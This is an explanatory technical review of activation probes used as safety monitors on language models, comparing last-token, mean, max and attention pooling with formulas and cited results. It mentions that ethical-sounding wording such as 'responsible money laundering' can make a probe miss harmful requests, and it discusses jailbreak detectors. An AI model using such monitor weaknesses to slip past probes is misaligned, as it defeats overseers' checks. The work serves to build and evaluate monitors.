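# Token Pooling and Attention Probes: Where Gains over Linear Probes Come From

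## What a probe reads and how many tokens become one score

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes while processing a text. Researchers first trained probes to learn what information a neural network holds at which depth. AI developers now also use them as monitors to flag, for example, requests for help with a cyberattack or conversations in which bad advice could do serious damage. Probes need little extra computation because the monitored model has already done nearly all of it. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that probes performed comparably to separate medium-sized language models on the same monitoring task, with about a millionth of the computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe work at Google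 DeepMind that contributed to the probes used against cyber-misuse in the deployed Gemini models.

The linear probe is the oldest and simplest design, and much recent work proposes more complex probes and reports gains over it. Every probe has to evaluate individual tokens (the words or word fragments in which a model processes text) and combine the results across tokens into one score. A complex probe's gain may come from doing either step better, or both.

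### From activation to token score

A language model processes tokens through a series of layers, and each layer computes one vector (a list of numbers) per token, called the token's activation at that layer. McKenzie and colleagues probed Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model with 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers each. They read only layer 31, which they chose by cross-validation on the training data. Training changes only the probe's parameters, not the model's.

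A linear probe turns an activation x into a score by a weighted sum:

s(x) = w·x + b

The vector w holds one weight for each coordinate of the activation, and b is a constant. One can picture w as a direction in activation space and the score as how far x lies along it. A sigmoid function often maps the score to a value between 0 and 1. There are several ways to find w. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used two of them to build linear probes. The first was logistic regression, which fits the best boundary between the two classes, and the second was the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones.

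An MLP probe (for multilayer perceptron) puts a small neural network where the weighted sum was. With one hidden layer its score is

s(x) = a·ReLU(Wx + c) + b

where W is a matrix of learned weights, a and c are learned vectors, and ReLU replaces every negative number by zero. That cut-off makes the scorer nonlinear. In a weighted sum each coordinate contributes the same amount whatever the values of the others. A hidden layer lifts this restriction, so that the mention of a software vulnerability could add to the score when the text also asks for working attack code, and add nothing in a history lesson.

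*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives three reasons to use linear probes: they are easy to train, easy to compare across layers, and hard to confuse with a large network that solves the task by itself. A nonlinear probe can find information that a linear one misses, but if it is flexible enough, a good result may reflect the probe's own power rather than anything the model had worked out. One check is to retrain the same probe on random labels. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) did this with an attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight, on the task of predicting the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 87.98% with the true labels and 28.24% with random ones, which is no better than chance. Whether the model or the probe did the computation matters for explaining a gain, though it may not matter to an operator who only wants to flag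 harmful requests.

### One label for many tokens

The people or models that label a monitor's training data usually label whole texts. In Kramár and colleagues' set-up, each training example has a matrix with one column of activations per token but only one yes-or-no label for the whole prompt, so the data doesn't show which tokens make a prompt harmful.

The number of tokens a probe reads varies enormously. In Bajwa and Poesio's training examples, the median number of tokens to read was six for deception and 58 for high-stakes requests. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, by He, Sel and colleagues (2026), exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons averaged about 3,000 tokens. The long harmless prompts in the Gemini tests averaged more than 900,000. He, Sel and colleagues also point out that a monitor that should step in while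 the model is still writing needs a prediction at every token, but its training labels cover only the exchange as a whole.

A probe needs two parts, a scoring function and a pooling method. The scoring function turns an activation vector into a number. When the vector comes from a single token, that number is the token score. Pooling, which many papers call aggregation, combines the vectors or scores of many tokens into one. Other papers divide probes the same way. Bajwa and Poesio define a probe as "an estimator crossed with a pooling strategy", and Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, write it as a readout function applied to a pooling function.

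The term "linear probe" describes only how each token is scored, not how the token scores become one score for the text. Suppose a linear scorer gives the three tokens of a text the scores −2, 6 and −1. A last-token probe uses the final score, −1, a mean-pooled probe uses the average, 1, and a max-pooled probe uses the highest, 6. With a threshold of 0, the mean-pooled and max-pooled probes flag the text, but the last-token probe doesn't. With a threshold of 3, only the max-pooled probe flags it.

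In practice, the three probes would not share the same w. Training adjusts the weights to make the pooled score fit the label, so a max-pooled probe learns from the highest-scoring token, while a last-token probe learns only from final tokens. Weights that suit one pooling rule need not suit another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions fitted at the last token and applied them to every token of the text. With max pooling, the result was worse than the last-token reading in every case. Because these are different classifiers, a claim that a new design beat "a linear probe" is incomplete without the pooling rule.

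### Averaging before or after scoring

Pooling can come before scoring or after it. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, first merge the activations into one vector and then apply the weights. The formulas of McKenzie and colleagues score every token and then merge the scores. If the scorer is linear and the pooling is an average, the order makes no difference, because the average of the weighted sums equals the weighted sum of the averages:

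(1/n) Σ (w·xⱼ + b) = w·((1/n) Σ xⱼ) + b

For an MLP, the order of averaging and scoring does matter. For example, suppose a text has two tokens with activations (u, v) of (4, 1) and (−2, 2), which average to (1, 1.5). The linear scorer is u + 2v, and the MLP is a single hidden unit, ReLU(u + 2v − 4).

| Scoring function | Score each token, then average | Average the activations, then score |
|---|---|---|
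| Linear: u + 2v | (6 + 2) / 2 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| MLP: ReLU(u + 2v − 4) | (2 + 0) / 2 = 1 | ReLU(4 − 4) = 0 |

The hidden unit responds to the token (4, 1), which exceeds its cut-off by 2. Averaging the tokens first gives a value exactly at the cut-off, so the unit no longer responds. With a threshold of 0.5 and the same weights, the probe would flag the text only if it averaged after applying the hidden unit.

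Papers are often imprecise about whether pooling comes before or after scoring. McKenzie and colleagues say their mean probe scores the mean activation, but their formula takes the mean of the scores. This is harmless because the two are equal. Kramár and colleagues say their MLP probe applies the network to the pooled vector, but their equation averages the network's outputs over the tokens, which defines a different classifier.

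With max pooling, the order of pooling and scoring matters even when the scorer is linear. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) defines max pooling as taking the largest value in each coordinate across the tokens. For the two tokens above, this gives the vector (4, 2), which the linear scorer scores as 8. The max probe of McKenzie and colleagues instead scores each token first and takes the highest score, which is 6.

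### Why the last token can stand for the whole text

Last-token pooling can work even though it discards every vector but one, because the model has already pooled some information across tokens. In each layer, attention lets a token's position take in a weighted average of information from its own and other positions. In a three-token example from *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the final position puts a weight of 30.9% on the first token, 44.0% on the second and 25.1% on itself. In the decoder-only models behind today's chatbots, a position can use only itself and earlier positions, so only the last token can draw on the entire text. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* therefore treats the last token's activation as containing a summary of what came before.

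The summary may be incomplete at the layer where the probe reads, because attention moves information over many layers and some of it arrives late. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), a study of how language models list several correct answers to one factual question, found that the last token gathers the relevant information in the final layers, with a marked effect from layer 28 on. Probes often read much earlier layers. Bajwa and Poesio used layers 12, 19 and 20 of 32, depending on the behaviour, and Kramár and colleagues used a layer from the middle of the model.

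A model may also store its summary at a token other than the last. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found attention heads in GPT-2 that write the sentiment of a short film review to the final occurrence of the word "movie", where other heads read it. Neither study concerned harmful requests, so they show that the transfer can be late or indirect, but not how much a last-token monitor loses as a result. Sarfati and colleagues make a general argument for pooling. Each activation holds only a compressed, filtered version of the earlier context, so combining positions can recover signal that no single position retains.

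### How to tell which probe is better

A probe produces a score, and an operator picks a threshold above which to act. At that threshold, the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the probe flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that it misses. The true positive rate, the share of harmful inputs it catches, is one minus the false negative rate. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

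Many papers avoid the choice by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Sarfati and colleagues explain it as a bet that a randomly drawn positive example will score higher than a randomly drawn negative one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. It depends only on the order of the scores, which makes it convenient for probes whose scores lie on different scales.

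Linear probes that differ only in pooling can have different AUROCs. Bajwa and Poesio trained logistic-regression probes on the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on real conversations, which GPT-4o had labelled as high or low stakes. The mean-pooled probe reached an AUROC of 0.774 and the last-token probe about 0.69. For sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user's false belief, the last-token probes did better than the mean-pooled ones.

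AUROC covers all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. A service with a million harmless requests a day would raise 10,000 false alarms at a false positive rate of 1%, so performance at or below that rate tends to matter most. Some papers therefore also report the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. They set the threshold so that 1% of harmless inputs exceed it, then measure what fraction of harmful inputs do.

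AUROC and the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate can give different impressions of a probe. The probes of McKenzie et al. had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on data unlike their training set, yet at a 1% false positive rate the best of them caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, against 55% for the best language-model monitor. He et al. started from a baseline with an AUROC of 97.40%. Their new training objective removed 31.2% of the remaining error, which is less than one percentage point of AUROC, but raised the true positive rate at 1% false positives by 35.55% over the baselines.

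### Two steps, four kinds of probe

Crossing two kinds of scoring with two kinds of pooling gives four kinds of probe.

| | Simple pooling (last token, mean or maximum) | Learned pooling (trained token weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear scoring | Linear probe, for example mean-pooled | Attention probe as McKenzie and colleagues define it |
| Nonlinear scoring | MLP probe, for example mean-pooled | MLP followed by attention, as in Kramár and colleagues |

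Moving along a row changes the pooling but not the scoring, and moving down a column does the reverse. Either move is a matched comparison if the layer, training data and tuning effort also stay fixed. Moving from the top left to the bottom right changes both the pooling and the scoring.

In the main results of Kramár and colleagues, a mean-pooled linear probe had a test error of 6.18% and an attention probe 3.53%. This error is a weighted average of false positive and false negative rates in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most. The attention probe learns its token weights, but it also first sends every activation through an MLP, unlike the attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues. The difference of 2.65 points may therefore come from the MLP, the learned weights, or the two combined, for instance if the weights help only once the MLP has reshaped the activations. This hardly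 matters for picking a probe to deploy, but explaining the gain would also require results for a mean-pooled MLP probe and an attention probe without the MLP, and the main results include neither. With all four errors on the same test data, one could calculate how much each change contributes.

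## Fixed pooling rules: last token, mean and maximum

Last-token, mean and max pooling have no trainable parameters, so the designer picks one in advance and training adjusts only the scoring function. *The Hidden States Cookbook* (2026), a study of classifying user intent in conversations, lists all three among the common choices but calls systematic comparisons between them sparse and domain-specific. Of the earlier results it cites, one favours mean pooling for judging sentiment and another favours max pooling for finding relations in biomedical text.

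### Where the evidence has to be

A linear scorer gives token j of an n-token text the score sⱼ = w·xⱼ + b. The table shows the result of each rule for a text whose four tokens score −1, −1, 4 and −1.

| Rule | Pooled score | Result for (−1, −1, 4, −1) | Tokens that shape w in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | sₙ | −1 | Only the final one |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | 0.25 | All, with equal weight |
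| Maximum | the largest of s₁, …, sₙ | 4 | Only the one that currently scores highest |

With a threshold of 1, only the max-pooled probe flags this text. The flag is correct if the third token is the one word that makes a request dangerous, but it is a false positive if the text is harmless and the token only resembles something dangerous. The maximum alone can't distinguish these cases.

Mean pooling works best when many tokens each carry weak evidence, because their errors cancel. Suppose a harmful text has the scores (1, 1, 1, 1) and a harmless one (−1, −1, 2, −1). Their means are 1 and −0.25, so mean pooling ranks them correctly, but their maxima are 1 and 2, so max pooling ranks the harmless text higher. However, irrelevant tokens dilute the mean. If four more tokens with a score of −1 follow the text in the table, its mean drops from 0.25 to −0.375 while its maximum stays at 4. In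 the mean-pooled baseline of Kramár and colleagues, as in any plain average, the influence of one token shrinks in proportion to the length of the input. Max pooling has the opposite problem, because each extra harmless token adds another chance of a high score.

With last-token pooling, the evidence can be anywhere in the input, provided attention has carried it to the final position by the layer the probe reads.

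The designer must also decide which tokens to pool. Bajwa and Poesio pool only the tokens inside a "detection mask", so their last token is the last one in the mask, not necessarily the last in the conversation. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) averages over the tokens the model generated and normally leaves out the prompt. "Last-token" results from two papers can therefore come from quite different positions, which matters for the evidence below.

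### Which tokens training uses

Training lowers a loss L, a number that measures how badly the pooled score S fits the label. Each step changes w by a small multiple of −g·v, where g is the rate at which L changes with S. The vector v depends on the pooling rule:

- last token: v = xₙ
- mean: v = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n
- maximum: v = xₖ, where k is the token with the highest score at that moment

A last-token probe is trained only on the last position, so nothing constrains the scores it would give at other positions. A mean-pooled probe is trained on all positions, but the text's label applies equally to the decisive word and to every "the" and "of" around it. Much of this irrelevant material is similar in both classes and cancels out over many examples, but the rest adds noise to the fit.

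At each training step, max pooling uses only the highest-scoring token in each text, and that token can change as w changes. On a harmless text, training lowers that token's score until another token scores higher, then lowers that one's. This suppresses the tokens that would cause false alarms. On a harmful text, training raises the score of whichever token is already highest, whether or not it has anything to do with the harm. Early in training, when w is still close to arbitrary, the probe can therefore learn to rely on the wrong cue.

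The simpler method of computing w, subtracting one class's average activation from the other's, requires knowing in advance which activations to average. This is clear for last-token and mean pooling, but in max pooling the highest-scoring token depends on w, which hasn't been computed yet. A tempting shortcut is to fit w at the last token and take the maximum only when scoring new texts.

### A last-token direction applied to every token

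*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reused directions fitted at the last token for its max-pooled probes, and the results were poor. Its mean-pooled probes used directions fitted to the averaged activations. The comparison covered three models and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. For truthfulness, the probes had to tell true from false answers to the questions in TruthfulQA, a standard test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. For sentiment, they had to tell positive from negative Yelp reviews. Only the tokens of the answer or review were pooled.

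| Concept | Model | AUROC, last token | Change with maximum | Change with mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | −0.051* | −0.016* |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | −0.092* | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | −0.101* | −0.013* |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | −0.043* | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | −0.078* | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | −0.054* | +0.009 |

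An asterisk marks a difference that was still significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The last token was significantly better in 8 of the 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. Six of those eight were against the maximum, which trailed by as much as 0.10 on truthfulness.

The experiment doesn't test whether max pooling is a bad rule in general, because it used a direction fitted only at the last token. Activations at intermediate tokens have different averages and a different spread from those at the last token. Suppose a direction separates the classes well at the last token, with scores around 1 and −1, but gives every comma a score of 3. The maximum is then 3 for any text with a comma, so the probe can't separate the classes in those texts. Training under max pooling would have lowered the comma scores, but fitting at the last token doesn't constrain them. The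 paper acknowledges this limit. Its max-pooling results cover only last-token directions, which worked poorly on the other tokens, and leave open how well directions trained on all positions would do.

The finding is still useful to a developer who has a good last-token probe and wants to run it continuously while a model generates text. The probe will probably need retraining first.

The mean-pooled column is a fairer test of pooling because each rule uses a direction fitted for that rule. The differences range from −0.016 to +0.015, and their sign varies with the concept. The paper suggests that averaging does no harm on reviews because their sentiment is spread over the whole text.

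### Two kinds of maximum

Everything so far concerns the maximum of token scores. The coordinate-by-coordinate maximum from the first section behaves differently because it takes the largest value of each coordinate across all tokens, so the resulting vector may not match the vector of any token in the text.

Whether a coordinate-by-coordinate maximum makes sense depends on what the coordinates stand for. If two tokens have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), their maximum is (1, 1), which shows that both signals occurred. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the same activations into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Their maximum is then (0.71, 0.71), which is identical to the first token's activation, so the second signal is lost even though the text hasn't changed. The mean and the last token don't have this problem, and neither does the maximum of token scores, because rotating w along with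 the activations leaves every score unchanged.

Coordinate-by-coordinate pooling therefore needs coordinates that are individually meaningful, and a sparse autoencoder can supply them. This network re-expresses each activation using a large dictionary of features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, with only a few active at any one token. Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested this approach at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. Their dictionary had about 512,000 features, with 64 active per token on average. They took the maximum of each feature over the text, kept the 1,000 features that differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on those. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews.

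The autoencoder features did much better with max pooling than at the last token alone, but max pooling lowered performance on the raw activations. Tillman and Mossing also pooled the feature values before the step that sets weak features to zero, and this worked equally well. The benefit therefore seems to come from the change of coordinates and not from discarding weak signals. In two of four tests on new kinds of data, the max-pooled feature probes did worse than plain last-token probes that had performed similarly on familiar data.

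*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports a similar pattern without an autoencoder. The experiment applied the same small neural network either before or after pooling to detect hallucinations. When raw activations were pooled first, max pooling did worse than mean pooling in nine of twelve settings. When the network first turned each token into learned features, max pooling led in all twelve. On one question-answering dataset with Llama-3.3-70B, applying the network before pooling raised the AUROC of max pooling from 0.880 to 0.937, while that of mean pooling went from 0.913 to 0.911. Across all settings, the order changed the mean-pooled results by at most 0.2 points, even though the scorer was nonlinear.

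A linear scorer followed by a maximum is the simplest version of this design, with w·x as the only learned feature. The poor results from pooling raw activations coordinate by coordinate therefore don't count against taking the maximum of token scores. Coordinate-by-coordinate pooling also does well in some cases. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, which classifies sentences by their environmental, social or governance content, found that the coordinate-by-coordinate maximum did best on the social and governance tasks and the last token did best on the environmental one. The paper's tentative explanation is that the environmental task was the easiest, so the last token may already have contained enough information.

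### Why results for the last token disagree

Some of the strongest evidence for the last token comes from work on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) presents detectors for models that accept both images and text. The AUROCs below are for two detectors on each of three middle layers of LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B.

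| Activations used | AUROC, range over layers and detectors |
|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 72.7–75.6% |
| Mean of the last five tokens | 89.4–92.5% |
| Last token | 96.4–98.6% |

The paper attributes the drop to dilution, in which tokens with irrelevant content swamp a sparse safety signal. The results fit this explanation, since averaging just five tokens causes a much smaller drop than averaging all of them. But the detectors use a three-layer network to compress the activation to 256 numbers, then compare its distance to harmless training examples with its distance to malicious ones, so they are not linear probes. They also read the layers where the last-token activations of harmless and malicious prompts were easiest to separate, which favours the last token. The choice of layer alone probably doesn't explain a gap of more than 20 points, but a mean-pooled linear probe might lose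 less on its own best layer.

*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) found the reverse. It compares 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts, including toxicity, frustration, academic tone and hedging. The tests use three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with the data and layer held fixed for each model. A two-level mean had the highest average AUROC, 0.7799, compared with 0.7640 for the last token. The plain mean was also in the top group. First-token pooling did badly everywhere, as expected, because the first position in these models can't use any other token.

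The average difference is only 0.016 partly because it includes concepts where the choice of rule hardly matters. On six of them every competitive rule scored above 0.90, and on several others even a method with access to much more information stayed near chance. On the six concepts of medium difficulty, the two-level mean beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. The last token's scores also varied more between models, with a spread of 0.026 compared with less than 0.009 for the plain mean. Here the choice of layer favoured mean pooling, because Agarwal picked the layer where it worked best. The effect was probably small, since the results at other layers ranked almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.96.

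A more likely reason for the disagreement is that "the last token" means something different in the two studies. In the jailbreak study, it is the final position of the prompt, just before the model starts its reply. Whether the model complies or refuses affects the next word, so that information is useful at this position. Most of Agarwal's texts are passages cut to between 300 and 500 tokens. At the end of such a passage, the model only has to continue the text, and whether the passage as a whole expressed frustration or hedging may have little effect on the next word.

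An experiment by Tillman and Mossing supports this explanation, though they did not design it to test pooling. After the passage, they added a question, such as whether it contains violence, and asked for "Yes" or "No". A probe on the last token, just before the answer, did better than a last-token probe without the question, especially when there were few training examples. Placing the question both before and after the passage helped only slightly more. The passage and the pooling rule stayed the same, but the added question made it useful for the model to collect the evidence at the last token.

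Tillman and Mossing suspect that max-pooled autoencoder features work because pooling collects from the individual tokens the information that the model itself collects when given the question. Combining the two methods brought little further gain, which is consistent with this explanation. However, adding the question requires the model to process the reformatted text again, which gives up some of the computational savings that make probes attractive.

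Sentiment was the exception in their results. With little training data, max-pooled features did worse than the last token, and autoencoder features taken only at the last token did better than max-pooled ones. Tillman and Mossing suggest that most of the signal in a short film review is present at its end, so the other tokens mainly add noise. In Agarwal's benchmark, however, film reviews were among the concepts where the last token lost. The best rule for the same label can evidently vary with the length of the text and where it stops.

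### Choosing a fair baseline

None of the three rules is a safe default, so a gain over one of them can disappear against another. On the medium-difficulty concepts in Agarwal's benchmark, a new design could beat the last-token probe by 0.04 AUROC and still do no better than the two-level mean. On the LLaVA jailbreak data, by contrast, a new design with an AUROC of 95% would be about 20 points ahead of mean pooling and still behind every last-token detector in the table.

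A fair comparison trains a separate linear probe under each fixed rule, as McKenzie and colleagues did for several rules on high-stakes conversations, and compares the new design with the best of them. The best rule has to be chosen on validation data, because choosing it on the test set would overstate the baseline's performance. Reusing one direction under all three rules is not enough, because it disadvantages every rule except the one used to train that direction.

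Switching from one fixed pooling rule to another changed AUROC by less than 0.02 in some of these experiments and by more than 0.20 in others. So if a complex probe beats a single linear baseline by a few points, the gain could come from better pooling, and the probe's scoring function may be no better than a weighted sum.

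## Attention probes: learning which tokens count

An attention probe learns from the training labels how much weight to give each token, so the designer doesn't have to choose in advance among the last token, the mean and the maximum. The scoring is still linear, and the probe adds only a second learned direction, which sets the weights.

### From logits to a weighted average

The basic version, as McKenzie and colleagues define it, has a query vector q and a value vector v, both as long as one activation. For a text with activations x₁ to xₙ, the computation has four steps:

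1. The query gives each token a logit, q·xⱼ, which can be any number.
2. The softmax function turns the logits into weights that are positive and add up to 1: αⱼ = exp(q·xⱼ) / (exp(q·x₁) + … + exp(q·xₙ)).
3. The value vector gives each token a score, sⱼ = v·xⱼ.
4. The output is the weighted average S = α₁s₁ + … + αₙsₙ.

If the matrix X holds one activation per row, the formula can be written as S = softmax(Xq)·(Xv). The softmax weights depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing. A token whose logit is 3 higher than another's gets about 20 times its weight.

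The previous section used a text whose four tokens score −1, −1, 4 and −1. With those scores fixed, the output depends on the logits:

| Logits | Weight of the third token | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0, 3, 0 | 0.87 | 3.35 |
| 0, 0, −3, 0 | 0.02 | −0.92 |

Unlike max pooling, an attention probe can distinguish a dangerous third token from a harmless one with the same score if their activations differ along q.

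McKenzie and colleagues illustrated this in a trained probe by plotting logits and token scores for two messages. In the first, "money" and "launder" had the highest token scores and also high logits, so the probe classified the message as high-stakes. In the second, "jammer" had a high token score, but the highest logits fell on "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the message as low-stakes. A user may be able to exploit this. In the paper's hand-written tests, ethical-sounding language could make the probe fail, as in prompts advocating "responsible money laundering".

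Bajwa and Poesio describe the steps in reverse order, first taking the weighted average of the activations and then applying the linear scorer. The result is the same, for the reason given earlier for the plain mean.

### Fixed rules as special cases

If q is zero, every logit is zero, every token gets the weight 1/n, and the probe is a mean-pooled linear probe. *ReLope* (2026), a method for deciding which queries need a larger model, uses an attention probe to predict whether the current model will answer correctly. It initializes q close to zero, so training starts near mean pooling and moves away from it only as far as fitting the labels requires.

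If q points in the same direction as v, the result is the softmax probe, in which one vector w does both jobs:

S = softmax(Xw/φ)·(Xw)

The temperature φ controls how strongly the weights favour high-scoring tokens. McKenzie and colleagues set it to 5. For the four-token text, the softmax probe outputs 0.35 at φ = 50, 1.38 at φ = 5 and 3.90 at φ = 1, moving from the mean (0.25) towards the maximum (4) as φ falls. Unlike the full attention probe, the softmax probe can't give a high-scoring token a low weight. In the second message above, it would give "jammer" more weight than any token with a lower score.

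Getting the last token out of the formula takes one more ingredient. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a version in August 2025 that adds a learned position bias p to the logits:

logit of token j = q·xⱼ + p·j

Ignoring the query's contribution, each token then gets eᵖ times the weight of the one before it. With q = 0 and p = 5, the last token gets 99.3% of the weight. The attention probe approaches a last-token probe as p → ∞ and a first-token probe as p → −∞.

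### One token, then two

If a text has a single token, its softmax weight is exp(q·x₁)/exp(q·x₁) = 1 for any q, so the output is v·x₁, which is a linear probe. An attention probe therefore can't extract anything from a single activation that a linear probe couldn't, and single-token examples can't train q.

With two tokens, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(q·x₁) gives

α₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−q·(x₁ − x₂))) = σ(q·(x₁ − x₂))

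where σ is the sigmoid function. The other weight is 1 − α₁, so

S = α₁ v·x₁ + (1 − α₁) v·x₂ = v·x₂ + σ(q·(x₁ − x₂)) · v·(x₁ − x₂)

The last term multiplies a sigmoid of one projection by another projection, so the output is nonlinear in the pair of activations. For example, if q·(x₁ − x₂) = 1, v·x₁ = 1 and v·x₂ = 0, the output is σ(1) = 0.73. If the output were linear, doubling both activations would double it to 1.46, but it rises to 2σ(2) = 1.76.

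The probe is nonlinear in this way even though it uses only two linear projections of each token, q·x and v·x. Two tokens with the same values for both have the same effect, however else they differ.

The product also lets one property of a token determine whether another counts. In the first section's example, a hidden layer let the mention of a software vulnerability count only when the text also asked for attack code. An attention probe can approximate this if the request for code raises the logit of the token that mentions the vulnerability. That logit must rise relative to those of other tokens, because raising all logits equally has no effect. The effect disappears when there is only one token, so it belongs to pooling, but it achieves some of what people usually expect from a nonlinear scorer.

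A single head outputs a weighted average of the token scores, which limits it to values between the lowest and the highest score. Without a position bias, it also can't count. If every activation occurred twice, each copy would get half the weight and the output would stay the same. Sarfati and colleagues compare attention pooling with covariance pooling, which records how the coordinates of the activations vary together across the text. A weighted average loses this information.

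### Several heads

An attention probe with H heads has a separate query and value vector for each head and adds up the results:

S = softmax(Xq₁)·(Xv₁) + … + softmax(Xq_H)·(Xv_H)

The weights within one head add up to 1, so two cues in the same text must share them. Suppose each cue scores 4, irrelevant tokens score 0, and the query puts nearly all the weight on whichever cues are present. A single head then gives about 4 whether the text contains one cue or both. If each cue has its own head, the output is about 4 for one cue and 8 for both.

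If all heads weighted the tokens identically, their value vectors would add up to one vector, and the probe would be equivalent to a single-head probe. A gain from more heads must therefore come from weighting the tokens in different ways, so it is still a pooling gain.

### A baseline that removed half the wins

The earliest attention probe that EleutherAI knows of appeared in February 2025, in a paper about sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features beat ordinary probes, mainly on the model Gemma-2-9B. When both used only the last token, the autoencoder features did better on 2.2% of datasets.

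Earlier work at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for such features when they were max-pooled over the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 randomly chosen datasets, and the share of wins rose to 19.6%. The ordinary probes still used only the last token, so the team added a single-head attention probe to the baselines and used validation data to choose between last-token and pooled versions for both the features and the baselines. The share of wins then fell to 8.7%.

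More than half of the apparent wins for a new kind of feature thus disappeared once the baseline could also pool tokens. Comparing a pooled MLP probe with a last-token linear probe would be the same mistake, even though the autoencoder is a different kind of scorer from the MLP.

The attention probe did better than last-token logistic regression on some datasets and worse on others. It raised the AUROC from 0.722 to 0.812 on hate speech and from 0.780 to 0.872 on whether a place in New York City is in Manhattan, but lowered it from 0.891 to 0.867 on recognising paraphrases. Choosing between the two probes on validation data keeps the gains and avoids most of the losses.

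*Reasoning Theater* reports a much larger difference on its task of predicting DeepSeek-R1's answers. The attention probe reached 87.98%, while a linear probe trained with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs reached 31.85%. The paper's explanation is that a probe has to read across the sequence, because the model doesn't represent its answer at every token and the answer it leans towards changes at particular tokens. A mean-pooled probe also reads across the sequence, so this explanation doesn't show how much the learned weights add to plain averaging.

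### EleutherAI's tests on Gemma models

EleutherAI compared attention probes with mean-pooled and last-token probes, using activations from three layers each of Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, two small open-weight models. Eleven datasets came from MOSAIC, an earlier project, and included jailbreak prompts, news topics, product reviews and short biographies. Others came from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a 2023 study of which neurons respond to which concepts. EleutherAI used the datasets from that study that had one label per text.

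EleutherAI trained the attention probes for 500 steps with AdamW, a standard optimiser for neural networks, starting the query at zero and the value vectors at random values. It trained the mean-pooled and last-token probes for 2,000 steps with LBFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss and suits small, smooth problems such as logistic regression. For every probe, it used five-fold cross-validation to choose among four strengths of weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero.

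On the MOSAIC datasets, mean-pooled probes generally beat last-token probes. Attention probes with eight heads were usually more accurate than mean-pooled probes, but attention probes with one head gave mixed results. Going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight.

On the Neurons-in-a-Haystack datasets, last-token probes generally beat mean-pooled probes. Even a single-head attention probe improved on mean pooling, but an eight-head probe was not clearly better than a last-token probe, and the results were noisy.

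The optimiser accounted for part of the differences. Mean-pooled probes did better with LBFGS than with AdamW, and the eight-head probes always beat the mean-pooled probes trained with AdamW and usually beat those trained with LBFGS. A fair comparison therefore trains each probe with a method that works well for it. Using AdamW for both would have overstated the gain from attention because the baseline would have been poorly trained, even though the experiment would have looked more carefully matched.

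EleutherAI concludes that attention probes are mostly comparable to whichever of the mean-pooled and last-token probes is better on a given dataset. This is useful when you don't know in advance which of the two to choose, but it implies little gain over a baseline that already uses the better one.

### How a general probe can lose to its own special case

With a strong enough position bias, EleutherAI's attention probe becomes a last-token probe, so the best possible attention probe fits the training data at least as well as the best last-token probe. But training may not find the best attention probe, and a better fit may not carry over to new texts.

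Training a last-token or mean-pooled logistic regression is a convex problem, which means that the loss has no inferior valleys in which an optimiser could get stuck. An attention probe loses this property because q and v depend on each other. In the notation of the previous section, training moves the two vectors along these directions:

- value: α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ
- query: α₁(s₁ − S)x₁ + … + αₙ(sₙ − S)xₙ

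On a harmful text, the query moves towards tokens that score above the current output. Early in training those scores come from a nearly random v, so the query may start to favour the wrong tokens, and v then learns mainly from them. This resembles the problem with max pooling but is milder, because every token keeps some weight. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a decisive token also starts with a weight of only 0.001, so at first it has little influence on either vector.

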